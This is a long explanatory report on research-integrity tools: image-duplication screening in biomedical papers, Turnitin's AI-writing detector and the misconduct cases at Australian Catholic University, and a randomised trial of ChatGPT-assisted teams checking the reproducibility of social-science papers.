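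The fourth step distinguishes copies from images that only look similar. Photographs of different cells may contain many similar specks, but the specks will not lie in the same arrangement. The step can still detect a cropped copy if enough of the shared area remains. If one panel is a crop showing half of another, the shared area covers all of the first panel and half of the second.

This approach fails on graphs because charts of quite different data can look almost the same. Cardenuto and colleagues left graphs out of their experiments and recommend statistical checks for them instead.

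### Innocent matches

A match shows that two images share content, which can happen for harmless reasons. In *Misconduct Detection* (2025), Paul Brookes, a University of Rochester biologist who has reported suspicious images since 2011, mentions enlarged insets beside the image they come from, preprints of the same paper, and pictures that many cancer researchers take from one public database.

Reused controls are another common cause. In a large experiment, several treatments may share one untreated sample, and the authors may show the same image of it more than once. Journals generally accept this if the authors disclose it in the caption, but some authors do not know they have to. Bowling Green State University also notes that researchers can legitimately use different regions of one large image in several papers. A journal's software may flag this, and some journals reject flagged papers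 without asking for an explanation.

Changes to a copied image are better evidence of intent than the match itself. Brookes accepts that an identical picture appearing twice in a figure could be a pasting mistake. A copy that someone has flipped, resized and recoloured for another paper is much harder to excuse, and he considers rotation by an angle other than a multiple of 90 degrees highly suggestive of deliberate manipulation. Authors have the original files, so an honest author can usually resolve a query about an image faster than anyone else.

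### What people and software find

People are poor at finding duplicates unaided. *How good are medical students and researchers in detecting duplications* (Mijatović, Žuljević and colleagues, 2025) reports a University of Split study in which 831 medical students and 26 researchers took a pen-and-paper test containing 34 duplications in blots, cell cultures and tissue sections. Students found a median of 10 (29.4%) and made 2 mistakes, while researchers found 11 (32.4%) and made 1. The difference was not significant, though 26 researchers are too few to rule out a modest advantage.

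Nobody could enlarge the printed images or raise their contrast, so a careful author working on a screen might do better. Proofig's *Reducing Retraction Risks* uses both percentages to promote the company's product, but they measure only how well people did. Mijatović and colleagues suggest that software may do better, but they did not test any on the same images.

For *A Quantitative Study of Inappropriate Image Duplication in the Journal Toxicology Reports* (2023), Sholto David, a biologist in Wales who investigates research images, examined 715 papers from one journal by eye, then checked them again with the software Imagetwin. He judged that 115 contained inappropriate duplications, of which he had found 74 (64%) by eye and missed 41. Library Learning Space's *An algorithm that takes just seconds to scan a paper* (2023), which reprints part of a *Nature* news report, gives the number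 found by eye as 63 and adds that the software found almost all of those. By either count, David spent months checking by eye and missed more than a third of the papers now known to have duplications.

David's true recall was probably lower still, since nobody knows how many duplicates both he and the software missed. Two researchers who publicly reviewed the preprint pointed out that he had also judged the software's flags alone. They also asked for examples of false positives. Without a count of false positives, the study can't show how much time an author would waste on bad flags.

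Evanko's *Use of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Tool for Detecting Image Duplication* reports a smaller comparison by the American Association for Cancer Research. Five editors checked 27 manuscripts by hand and then with Proofig. By hand, they found 5 duplications in 3 manuscripts and took an average of 8 minutes per manuscript. With Proofig, they found 11 duplications in 8 manuscripts and took an average of 4.4 minutes. The editors already knew the manuscripts when they used the software, which may explain some of the time saved.

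Software also misses duplicates that people find. In *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies*, Aquarius, van de Voort and colleagues (2025) checked 608 papers on a type of brain bleed, both with Imagetwin and by eye. They classed 243 as problematic, nearly all because of images, and found some of these only by eye. Results can also depend on the file. A scan of a whole PDF may miss a duplicate that a scan of one high-resolution image from the same paper finds, or the reverse. An author who scans a PDF once and gets no flags may therefore still have duplicates in the paper.

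Images made or altered by AI are a larger gap in screening. Imagetwin and Proofig "have trouble" with them, according to Elisabeth Bik, a microbiologist known for finding duplicated images, in Times Higher Education's *New tools help detect fraudulent images in scientific papers* (2026). *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes* (Luo, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that 24 experienced researchers also had trouble, identifying AI-altered figures with 50.5% accuracy, about the same as guessing.

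Independent figures for the software's recall and precision are still scarce. One reason, according to Cardenuto and Rocha (2021) in *Benchmarking Scientific Image Forgery Detectors*, is that real cases are too legally sensitive for researchers to build an open test set from them. They made 39,423 artificial examples instead. Most of the other figures come from companies. For example, the publisher Wiley had just adopted Imagetwin when it claimed that the software found more than three times as many problems as human reviewers in a pilot there (Information Today, *Wiley strengthens its research integrity efforts for images*).

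### What became of the flags

Journals have published better records of image screening than universities have. Besides the cancer association, the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) reported on a year of screening at its 15 journals in *ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy* (Chaturvedi, Hibbard and colleagues, 2025).

| | Cancer association (Evanko) | ASM (Chaturvedi and colleagues) |
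|---|---|---|
| Software | Proofig | Imagetwin |
| Period | January 2021 to May 2022 | March 2023 to March 2024 |
| Manuscripts screened | 1,367 | 2,627 |
| Manuscripts with a confirmed duplication | 195 (14%) | 248 (9.4%) |
| Rejected, withdrawn or acceptance revoked | 5 (0.4%) | 6 (0.2%) |

Both organisations had staff check the flags before contacting anyone. At ASM, a specialist inspected each flagged pair and then laid one image over the other in Photoshop, which subtracts their colour values and shows solid black where they are identical. Only matches that passed every stage went to the ethics team. At the cancer association, editors sent 207 queries to authors, of which 12 did not concern duplications. The software and editors together therefore had a precision of 94%. Neither organisation reports how many flags its staff rejected beforehand, and an author who uses the software alone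 will have to review those kinds of flags too.

Authors gave ordinary explanations for most duplications. In the cancer journals, they described 63% as unintentional and 28% as deliberate reuse for presentation. ASM's authors had often left a placeholder image in the figure or reused a control. By contrast, Bik, Casadevall and Fang (2016), in *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications*, found problematic figures in 3.8% of 20,621 published papers and thought that at least half looked deliberately manipulated. They judged the images by appearance, while the journals relied largely on the accounts of authors, who have a reason to prefer an innocent explanation. ASM did ask for the original data when necessary, and it revoked acceptance in six cases where the authors could not produce the data or explain the problem.

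Ohio State tells its researchers that around a third of peer-reviewed articles get flagged for image issues. That figure, though plausible, is a poor guide to how many papers have serious problems. Proofig, a vendor, quotes the image analyst Jana Christopher as saying that 20% to 35% of manuscripts she screened for journals were flagged, and that 1% to 8% of cases ended with the journal rescinding acceptance. *The changing roles of scientific journals* describes an audit of 200 manuscripts at the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* in 2018–19. Of these, 27.5% had problematic images, but the journal withdrew only two acceptances.

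### Private help or monitoring

Bowling Green has chosen not to see its researchers' uploaded images or individual results. It receives only totals, such as the number of documents analysed and items flagged, and calls the service a support tool, "not a monitoring or compliance system". However, Proofig also tells universities that campus-wide adoption provides "audit-ready reporting" for their integrity offices.

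The journal figures support keeping screening results private. At ASM's rates, about 94 of every 1,000 screened manuscripts would contain duplications, and two of those would have their acceptance revoked. A university that collected every result would have to look into all 94 to find the two, and even those two might not be fraud. ASM exchanged an average of 14 emails per duplication. Researchers would also have good reason to avoid a service that could turn a pasting mistake into an inquiry, although nobody seems to have measured how many would. Mistakes by those who avoided it would reach the journal uncorrected. ASM estimates that its staff spend about 1.5 hours resolving a figure problem before publication and up to 10 hours afterwards.

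But privacy also protects researchers who fake figures. They get a list of everything the software noticed, and can replace those panels and scan again until the list is empty. Cosmos' *Science journals will use AI to find image fraud* reports that the *Science* journals use Proofig too, so their own scan would probably find nothing either. A researcher could also photograph two separate areas of one tissue slide and present them as different experiments. Aquarius and colleagues note that such images cannot be detected as duplicates because they do not overlap.

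Brookes advises against taking suspicions to authors first, since they may destroy the original files, but only the author sees the results of private screening. He also describes a journal that answered allegations about a paper by saying Proofig had found no problems, although users of PubPeer, a website where researchers comment on published papers, had documented many. A dishonest author could use a clean report from a university's service in the same way.

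Proofig's price starts at about a dollar per image, according to Brookes, so Bowling Green is giving dishonest researchers little that they could not buy themselves. The more serious problem is that the university may pay for a scan that finds a faked figure and never learn about it.

Northwestern tries to reduce this drawback by telling researchers to contact its integrity office if a flag can't be an honest error, or if they are unsure. Someone who faked a figure is unlikely to follow that advice, but it could help a professor who finds something alarming when scanning a student's or collaborator's figures. That is probably this kind of service's best chance of exposing misconduct. Rochester goes further, because its research office handles Proofig requests and presumably sees the results, but a researcher with something to hide can choose not to request a scan.

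A university could leave the uploads private and scan its published papers instead, as outsiders already do. According to Times Higher Education's *Scientific sleuthing*, David sued the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, a Harvard affiliate, shortly after blogging about duplicated images in its work, and the institute agreed to pay $15 million to settle. But scanning after publication is a poor substitute for catching errors early. Of the 243 problematic papers that Aquarius and colleagues identified, publishers had corrected 55 and retracted 19 by July 2025.

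None of the four universities appears to have published any results. Bowling Green's totals would show how much researchers use the service, but not how many flags were real or whether anyone fixed the figures. Brookes notes that Imagetwin has buttons for marking each flag as real or false. A university could ask for the number of flags marked each way without seeing any images, though it would be relying on authors to mark their own flags honestly.

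## AI-writing detectors and misconduct decisions at Australian Catholic University

AI-writing detectors estimate whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Universities use them mostly on students' work, where a flag can start a misconduct case. At Australian Catholic University (ACU), the detector's score was visible to staff but not to students, according to *Turnitin AI detection false positive risks*, a 2023 ACU notice to staff. By contrast, American researchers who screen their own images see the flags first and can fix their figures in private.

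The detector came from Turnitin, a company whose plagiarism software many universities already used. In October 2025, the ABC News article *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) reported that ACU had recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The figures came from internal documents. Tania Broadley, a deputy vice-chancellor, called them "substantially overstated". She said that ACU dismissed around a quarter of all referrals after investigation and that AI featured in about half of the confirmed breaches. She would not comment on how many students ACU had wrongly accused.

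These figures don't fit together easily. If 90% of the 6,000 referrals concerned AI, then 5,400 were about AI and 600 were about something else. Other misconduct made up about half of the confirmed breaches, so there were at most about 600 confirmed breaches of each kind. Dismissals would account for another 1,500 referrals, which leaves more than 3,000 that ended some other way. Many may have ended as "poor academic practice", a lesser finding that leads to study-skills advice. Or the leaked figures may be too high, as Broadley says. But unless the 90% is badly wrong, ACU confirmed misconduct in only a small share of its AI referrals.

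Times Higher Education's *AI 'double-edged sword' increases anxiety among students* later said the ABC had reported that thousands of ACU students who had done nothing wrong "incurred sanctions". Bergin's article does not support this, because the 6,000 cases it reports are allegations. It does show that an allegation can do harm before anyone has ruled on it.

### One referral, step by step

ACU's *Student Academic Misconduct Procedure* sets a deadline for most steps. The table follows the current version. Under its 2023 rules, ACU already gave students the relevant documents and ten working days to reply.

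| Step | Who acts | Working days allowed | Material to hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary analysis | The academic in charge of the subject | 5, plus 1 to pass the case on | Essay, detector report, assignment instructions, informal questions to the student |
| Decision to proceed | Academic integrity officer | 5 | The file from the subject leader |
| Reply | Student | 10 | Documents relevant to the allegation |
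| Decision | Academic integrity officer | 10 | The file, the student's reply, an interview if there is one |

A faculty committee of three takes over if the officer thinks the case deserves a heavier penalty than an officer can impose.

ACU told staff in 2023, and again in *Identifying AI use in misconduct cases*, that a detector's score was an initial flag and should never be the sole evidence for a referral. Staff were to look for other signs, such as invented references, which a lecturer can check in minutes. But ACU's *General Academic Integrity matters* also lists bland expression, correct grammar, few typing errors and writing above the student's usual standard. A lecturer can therefore meet the requirement for further evidence by adding "correct grammar" to a high score, without testing anything. These signs of style may also add little to the score, because detectors respond to style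 too.

The subject leader could ask the student about the essay before referring it, which was probably the best chance to check whether the flag was correct. The student might still have had drafts and could have explained the argument to someone who taught the subject. However, the students Bergin interviewed said they heard about the allegations at the end of the semester.

The integrity officer is an academic, but the procedure does not require them to be from the student's discipline. Students complained that they had to meet staff who knew "little" about their degrees. Turnitin highlighted 84% of one paramedic student's essay as AI-written. When the student asked for further evidence, ACU sent a copy of the essay that was identical to Turnitin's report but without the highlighting. The student had received the documents, as the rules require, but they contained no evidence that the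 student could rebut.

The student sent back dozens of pages to show how they had written the essay. Integrity officers also asked students for handwritten notes and internet search histories, a practice that Broadley says has ended. Such material can support a student's account, but demanding it reverses the burden of proof, and students who keep no notes have little to offer.

The deadlines in the table add up to 31 working days, or just over six weeks, but ACU took six months to clear Madeleine, a final-year nursing student. The procedure calls for a "Results Withheld" grade when an investigation is still open at the end of the study period, so her transcript was incomplete while she applied for graduate jobs. She believes this was one reason she did not get a position. ACU told another student that ten weeks was an acceptable time to issue an infringement, citing the number of referrals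 and staff shortages. Broadley acknowledged that some investigations had been too slow and said the university regretted the effect on students.

Broadley also said that ACU immediately dismissed any case in which the detector was the only evidence. Bergin obtained emails and documents indicating that the university regularly relied on the detector's report alone. Both accounts could be partly true if such cases waited weeks in a queue but officers dismissed them promptly after reading them. They could also be true if staff counted weak signs, such as good grammar, as additional evidence.

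On 12 March 2025, ACU (2025) announced that it would turn off the detector from 17 March, initially as a pilot. CAQA's *The problem that no one can outsource to an algorithm*, a consultancy article, lists concerns about reliability, missed AI text and a lack of transparency for students among the reasons. Staff can still refer students based on other evidence. In September 2025, one student complained online about being accused over the wording of a patient's heart rate.

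### A score with nothing to look up

A second person can check whether a reference exists by searching for its title, and whether an image was copied by laying it over the original. Plagiarism software shows the passage that a student may have copied. AI detectors cannot provide this kind of evidence, as *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out, so nobody can check their results against a source.

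Running another detector may only produce a conflicting result. Tan and Cheong report in *Fuss over AI detectors in university assessments is unnecessary* that Turnitin scored an essay by a student at Adelphi University in New York as 100% AI-generated, while two other detectors classed it as entirely human. In January 2026, a New York court annulled the finding against the student because of problems with both the basis for the university's decision and its appeal process.

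Even the score itself is easy to misread. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) lists three things a score of 98% might mean, namely the probability that AI wrote the essay, the probability that the student used AI at some point, or the fraction of the text that looks like AI. Turnitin's percentage is the last of these, so the paramedic student's 84% was the share of the essay that the software attributed to AI. A busy officer could easily read it as an 84% chance of guilt.

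*Show, Don't TELL* (2026) proposes detectors that give reasons for their verdicts. A student could respond to those reasons, but an explanation that a passage is formulaic would still describe its style without showing who wrote it.

### How detectors score text

*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) sorts detectors into three families. The simplest detectors measure how predictable the words are to a language model. They often use *perplexity*, which is 20 if the model gives each word a probability of one in 20. Low perplexity counts as a sign of AI, since models tend to choose likely words. The second family uses these probabilities in subtler ways, for instance by comparing the predictions of two models. The third consists of classifiers, which developers train on large collections of human and AI text to tell the two apart.

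All three analyse only the wording. People writing in a second language often use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences, which can make their work look predictable. Park and colleagues tested how far style alone changes the result by comparing 135,389 academic documents by non-native speakers with versions that professional editors had revised without changing the content. On documents from before ChatGPT, editing raised the false alarm rate of one detector, Fast-DetectGPT, from 25.2% to 31.6%, but lowered that of another, MAGE, from 16.7% to 7.6%.

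### How often detectors accuse honest writers

The best-known result against detectors is from 2023, when Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven of them on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. As *Who Wrote This?* recounts, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays on average, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector. After ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary, the average fell to 11.6%. Turnitin replied that its tool treated native and non-native writers significantly differently only on texts shorter than its 300-word minimum.

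The leading commercial detectors have done far better in recent tests. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) checked essays that applicants to an American master's programme wrote before ChatGPT was available. Epoch AI, a research group, tested June 2026 versions of the detectors on passages by well-known writers. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) used published abstracts from 2013 to 2015.

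| Test | Human-written texts | Detector | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isley and colleagues | Application essays, 2020–2022 | GPTZero, high-confidence "AI" verdicts | 0.1% to 0.3% |
| Isley and colleagues | The same essays | Pangram, "AI" verdicts | 0.0% to 0.1% |
| Epoch AI | 495 passages | GPTZero and Pangram | 0% |
| Epoch AI | The same passages | Originality.ai | 4% |
| Karr and colleagues | 306 abstracts | GPTZero and Pangram | 0% |
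| Park and colleagues | Second-language academic documents, 2018–2022 | 13 publicly available detectors | 0% to 100% |

Isley and colleagues found no higher false alarm rate for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test, which is good evidence that the bias found in 2023 does not affect every current detector. But applicants to a competitive master's programme probably write better English than many first-year students. Park and colleagues' range also shows how much results depend on the product, and *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) found that open-source tools misjudged up to 78% of human text. None of these recent tests covers Turnitin, so they cannot show how often ACU's detector was wrong.

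The low rates also apply only to writing without any AI help. When Karr and colleagues had a language model polish the wording of abstracts, GPTZero flagged 38% to 49% of the polished versions and Pangram flagged 64% to 80%. A model had indeed changed these texts, but a detector's score can't be used to tell whether it also supplied the ideas. When the researchers disguised AI-written texts with software called a "humanizer", each detector flagged fewer than 4%. A student who openly polishes an essay with AI may therefore be more likely to be flagged than one who deliberately disguises AI writing.

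### A year of essays

Suppose 30,000 students each submit eight essays a year, or 240,000 essays. Jha (2026), in *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI*, reports Turnitin's estimate that 10% of Australian submissions between October 2025 and April 2026 were more than 80% AI-written. If AI wrote 10% of these essays and students wrote the other 216,000 unaided, a detector with a false alarm rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag 216 essays. If it also caught 90% of the AI-written essays, or 21,600, then 99% of its flags would be correct.

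Nearly all of the detector's flags here are correct, but nobody can tell which 216 are wrong. Most of the hypothetical reference checker's flags were wrong, but a person could check each one quickly. The detector's accuracy also encourages automation bias, since an officer who upheld every flag would be right 99 times out of 100.

On the 2022 essays, GPTZero's false alarm rate rises to 1.6% at a looser threshold that also counts low-confidence and "mixed" verdicts as flags, which would mean about 3,456 false flags a year. If the errors were independent, an honest student who writes 24 essays during a degree would have a 2.4% chance of at least one false flag at the stricter threshold and a 32% chance at the looser one. The errors probably aren't independent, so some students would be falsely flagged several times.

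### What markers notice

Without a detector, markers miss most AI writing they are not looking for. In a 2024 study, researchers at the University of Reading added exam answers written by ChatGPT to the normal marking, and 94% were not flagged. According to *Education and Training Assessment and Artificial Intelligence*, the answers got the same grades as real students' work or better, and went unflagged partly because academics hesitate to report a suspicion they cannot verify. The 94% may therefore include some answers that markers doubted but let pass.

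People are better at spotting AI writing when they are asked directly to look for it. Isley and colleagues gave five admissions officers up to 100 essays each, half of them AI-written according to GPTZero. The officers' AUC was 0.70, better than chance but far below that of the commercial detectors. One officer gave nearly every essay the same rating. *Confidence without consensus?* cites equally mixed results from studies of specialists judging research abstracts, ranging from near-total failure to reasonable accuracy.

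Practice with AI seems to help people recognize AI writing more than academic experience does. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (2025) reports that a majority vote of five such people misjudged only one of 300 articles, matching the best commercial detector. No university could assign five readers to every essay, but a panel might be feasible for disputed ones. Its members could at least point to the passages that persuaded them, though they would still be judging style.

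Markers are harder to assess when they use a detector, because the score may influence their judgment. *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing* argues that a single percentage can change how a teacher reads a paper, so the software's accuracy is only part of the problem. ACU did not ask lecturers to record their own opinion before seeing the score. In its guidance, it described the score as sometimes the first sign of AI use and told staff to then look for others.

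Lecturers can still suspect students of using AI after the detector is turned off. The admissions office that Isley and colleagues studied prohibited AI but did not screen essays for it. Each AI-written essay still lowered an applicant's chance of admission by an estimated 1.5 percentage points, after adjustment for hundreds of other characteristics. Officers also gave lower marks to essays they believed were AI-written. If lecturers do the same, students will lose marks without facing an allegation they can answer or receiving a decision they can appeal.

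### Keeping the score as one piece of evidence

Supporters of detectors generally accept that a score should not decide a case. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) recommends supplementing it with other information whenever possible. In FutureFive's *The integrity panic is bigger than the problem* (2026), Turnitin's regional director proposes that a teacher compare flagged work with the student's usual writing, then talk to the student, and then offer a genuine appeal. Turnitin has an interest in keeping its detector in use, but this sequence is sensible. A university without a detector will also miss some cheating that a good one would catch.

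However, the conversation has to test something. The University of Melbourne still uses Turnitin's detector but says the result is not definitive proof. UMSU, the Melbourne student union, describes a hearing at which the only question was why the student's writing might have been flagged as AI-generated. Few students could answer that, since they cannot see what triggered the result. The university dropped the allegation a week later.

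Karr and colleagues recommend using drafts, revision histories, disclosure of AI use and the author's own explanation of the work as evidence. Staff can examine these, and a student's inability to explain an essay's central argument is a better reason for concern than a detector's percentage score. But students can fake drafts, and some honest students explain themselves badly under pressure. The University of Western Australia's *New research shows students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct* reports extremely severe anxiety in more than half of 22 students who had faced allegations. The sample is small, and the most distressed students may have been more likely to volunteer.

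### Supervised assessment and Australian policy in late 2026

Australia's higher education regulator, the Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency (TEQSA), has encouraged universities to rely less on detection. *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence* (Lodge, Bearman and colleagues, 2025), a guide TEQSA commissioned, calls detecting AI use with certainty "all but impossible". It advises universities to permit AI within set limits, design tasks where its use doesn't matter, or supervise students directly, for example in oral presentations, in-class work, practical demonstrations or written exams.

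The guide describes three ways to organise this:

- A university can plan a few supervised assessments across a whole degree. This needs fewer of them, but teaching teams must coordinate closely, and it suits professional degrees better than flexible ones.
- It can put at least one supervised task in every subject and require students to pass it. This is quicker to introduce, though it depends on dozens of lecturers each running a secure task and may lead to too many exams.
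- It can combine the two, for instance by coordinating assessment within a major and leaving other subjects to supervise their own tasks.

In a supervised assessment, an examiner can observe whether the student can do the work instead of having to judge who wrote an essay. Supervision also has drawbacks that a detector does not, because a three-hour exam is a poor test of the ability to research a subject for six weeks, and supervising thousands of students takes staff time. The University of Sydney tries to preserve both kinds of work with a "two-lane" system, which allows AI in certain assessments. Danny Liu, who helped develop it, told Bergin that the aim was to verify learning rather than catch cheating.

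TEQSA reissued the guide in June 2026, but it is advisory. The agency has more power over registration and course accreditation, and its *TAFE Talks* (2025) announced plans to consider how well providers manage AI risks when making those decisions. A parliamentary review had also recommended considering changes to the national standards that universities must meet.

Universities are still taking different approaches. In September 2026, UNSW in Sydney announced new measures against AI cheating while extending a university version of ChatGPT to 80,000 students, staff and researchers (iTnews, *UNSW reveals new measures to deal with AI cheating*). A month later, Times Higher Education's *New 'trust mark' promises to certify 'personally earned' degrees* (2026) covered a proposed standard, backed by a former Australian chief scientist, to guarantee that graduates did their own work.

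In a 2026 YouGov survey of more than 1,200 Australian students, 52% named a false accusation of cheating among their top three fears about AI, Times Higher Education reported. ACU responded that a flag leads to further review, "not an automatic finding of misconduct". The same rule was in place in 2024, when the paramedic student asked for evidence and received their own essay.

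## A randomised trial of 103 teams checking published social science

Anyone with a paper's original data and code can check its statistical analysis by *computational reproduction*, which means running the code on the data and comparing the output with the published numbers. Leading journals in economics and political science now require authors to share their data and code.

Published numbers sometimes fail this check. The New York Times (2026) reported that the SCORE project reran the original code for 143 papers. About 9% of the results were completely different from the published ones, and another 14% were only roughly the same. In *Computational Reproducibility and Robustness of Empirical Economics and Political Science Research*, Brodeur, Ankel-Peters and colleagues (2026) reproduced more than 85% of the claims in 110 recent articles.

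The work is also expensive. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, put the average cost at about $365 per study across ten top economics journals. They ran a randomised trial to test whether ChatGPT could help.

### How the trial worked

The Institute for Replication, a project led by the University of Ottawa economist Abel Brodeur, held seven one-day events between February and November 2024. It recruited 288 researchers, from master's students to professors, and randomly placed them in 103 teams, usually of three people. It then randomly assigned each team to one of the trial's three groups.

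| Arm | Teams | People | What the people could do | Role of ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only | 33 | 92 | Read and run everything, without any AI | None |
| AI-assisted | 35 | 93 | Read and run everything | Whatever the team asked for |
| AI-led | 35 | 103 | Pass files to ChatGPT and carry out its instructions | Directed all the work |

The AI-assisted teams carried out a combined check that was neither sequential nor parallel. They could consult ChatGPT whenever they liked and saw its answers while forming their own views.

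AI-led teams were not allowed to read the article, the code or the data. They uploaded these files to ChatGPT with a screenshot of the table to reproduce, and asked it to do the analysis. ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-4 and later GPT-4o, could run Python, but the original code was in the statistical languages Stata or R. If ChatGPT's own attempt failed, the team could use their own computers to run code it supplied. The organisers relied on the teams to follow these rules honestly.

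The twelve studies came from leading journals in economics, political science and psychology. The institute had already found coding errors in all of them but had not made its findings public, so ChatGPT could not look the errors up. The errors were researchers' own mistakes, which avoids the main weakness of planted errors. But like the BMJ trial, this one included no error-free papers, so it gives no false alarm rate.

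### Three tasks in seven hours

Each team first had to reproduce a few results that Brodeur had chosen for their importance to the article. The organisers had already reproduced these results with only small changes, such as correcting file paths, so every team could in principle succeed.

The second task was to find coding errors. The organisers classed an error as major if it could in theory affect the claims being tested. Other errors, such as a missing software package, were minor.

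*Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, gives an example from a study of arrests, convictions and terrorism in the European Union. The study's stated measure of terrorism was the inverse hyperbolic sine of attacks per head of population, ln(x + √(x² + 1)). This function behaves much like a logarithm for large values but is also defined at zero, where it equals 0. Countries without attacks should therefore have had a value of 0, but in the data their values were positive.

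The same study also recorded zero attacks for some countries in the years before they joined the EU. Its source covered only member states, so those entries should have been "missing". After one of the reproducers sent a formal comment to *Nature Human Behaviour*, the journal added an editor's note to the article.

Errors like these don't stop the code from running. To notice the first one, a checker has to compare the article's description of the variable with the values in the data, and know what the function does at zero.

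For the third task, each team proposed and ran up to two *robustness checks*, extra calculations that test whether a result holds under a different but reasonable method. The organisers counted a check as good if it was clear, feasible, new and relevant to the study's method. A corrected rerun of faulty code also counted.

### What the teams found

The table gives the published results. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the spread of results in each arm. (The article labels these spreads as standard errors, but they match standard deviations.)

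| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average time to reproduce, successful teams only | 82 minutes | 93 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 (0.8 to 2.6) | 0.74 (0.4 to 1.1) | 0.23 (0.0 to 0.4) |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 (0.4 to 1.6) | 1.40 (0.5 to 2.3) | 0.69 (0.1 to 1.2) |
| Proposed at least one good robustness check | 100% | 100% | 83% |
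| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |
| Ran two good robustness checks | 79% | 80% | 46% |

AI-led teams did worst on every measure, and by a wide margin on most. Most of their weak robustness checks were either unclear or repeats of analyses the original authors had already run.

Teams assisted by ChatGPT reproduced results at about the same rate as teams working without it, but the trial was too small to establish that the rates were equal. After Brodeur and colleagues adjusted for team size, event, software and academic rank, the assisted teams' rate could have been anywhere from 14 percentage points lower to 11 points higher.

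The assisted teams also found fewer than half as many major errors as the human-only teams. The adjusted difference was 1.02 errors per team (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 1.74).

The two tasks measure different things. All twelve studies contained coding errors, yet 63 of the 68 human-only and AI-assisted teams reproduced the published results, because rerunning faulty code gives the same faulty number. Successful reproduction shows that the researchers shared the right files and reported their output accurately, but a journal that checked nothing else would have passed all twelve studies.

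Such errors can mislead people outside universities. City Journal describes a 2021 study of technology clusters that a charity found useful in its funding decisions. The charity hired the economist Michael Wiebe to extend the study, and he discovered coding and other technical errors that undermined its conclusions.

The average team missed about 85% of the known errors in its study. The adjusted differences between the arms imply recall of roughly 22% for human-only teams, 18% for assisted teams and 7% for AI-led teams. The BMJ's reviewers found around 30% of major planted errors, though reading a manuscript and searching through code are too different for a close comparison.

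Teams also reported an average of 0.68 errors that were not real, compared with about 1.9 that were, so roughly a quarter of the errors they reported were false alarms, with no significant difference between the arms.

### How firm the main finding is

The article compares assisted and human-only teams on seven main outcomes and reports a significant difference only for major errors. If the outcomes were independent and ChatGPT had no effect, at least one of the seven would still look significant about 30% of the time. The adjusted result (p = 0.006) remains significant after a strict correction for testing seven outcomes, but the unadjusted one (p = 0.049) does not.

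The counts themselves changed between the two versions of the paper, although the teams and their work were the same.

| Errors found per team | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major, 2025 version | 1.36 | 0.63 | 0.23 |
| Major, 2026 version | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor, 2025 version | 1.42 | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Minor, 2026 version | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

The organisers presumably reclassified some errors and accepted others they had initially excluded. Assisted teams found fewer major errors than human-only teams in both versions, but the arm that found more minor errors in one version found fewer in the other. In the published count, assisted teams found about four-fifths as many errors in total as human-only teams, so much of the difference between the arms depends on which errors the organisers considered major. The two arms did not differ significantly in the share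 of known errors they missed.

The gap also seems to come from the teams working in Stata. In the 2025 analysis, assisted Stata teams found about one fewer major error than human-only Stata teams, while assisted and human-only R teams found almost exactly the same number. ChatGPT may have been less useful with Stata, but the Stata and R teams also worked on different studies, so the difference could equally come from the kinds of errors in those studies.

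Chance may also have slightly favoured the human-only arm, whose teams averaged 9.4 years of coding experience, compared with 8.0 in the assisted arm. That difference was not statistically significant, and the adjustment for academic rank would cover only part of it. It is probably too small to explain a gap of this size, but it is a reason to treat the exact figure with caution.

### Why assistance might have hurt

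Because the organisers assigned teams at random, the trial is good evidence that being in the AI-assisted arm led teams to find fewer major errors. It doesn't show which part of being in that arm was responsible. Besides having ChatGPT, assisted teams had to complete an hour of training and save their conversations, and they knew that other teams were working without AI. The explanations for the gap are conjecture, though some fit the evidence better than others.

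In the 2025 version, Brodeur and colleagues suggested that assisted teams may have trusted ChatGPT too much and followed its suggestions without looking further, which would be automation bias. Teams that sent more than the median of 19 prompts found an average of 0.53 major errors, while those that sent fewer found 0.72. In the published version, however, teams that used ChatGPT less found fewer errors. Neither difference was significant. Teams also chose how much to use ChatGPT, and some may have sent more prompts because they were stuck.

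The assisted teams reported slightly fewer false errors than the human-only teams, which suggests that they did not believe ChatGPT's mistaken claims about the code. If they did trust ChatGPT too much, it was probably by not looking for errors themselves, for instance after it had summarised the code without mentioning a problem.

Writing prompts may also have taken attention away from the code, though it is unlikely to have used up much of the day. Assisted teams that reproduced their results had more than five hours left on average, and half of all assisted teams sent 19 prompts or fewer. In the organisers' focus groups in April 2025, participants described "prompt fatigue", but it was worst among AI-led teams. Members of assisted teams said they had given ChatGPT small jobs, such as writing routine code and locating files, and kept the thinking for themselves. They also believed that it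 had made them faster, which the timings do not support. All 25 participants knew the trial's main results by then, which may have influenced what they remembered.

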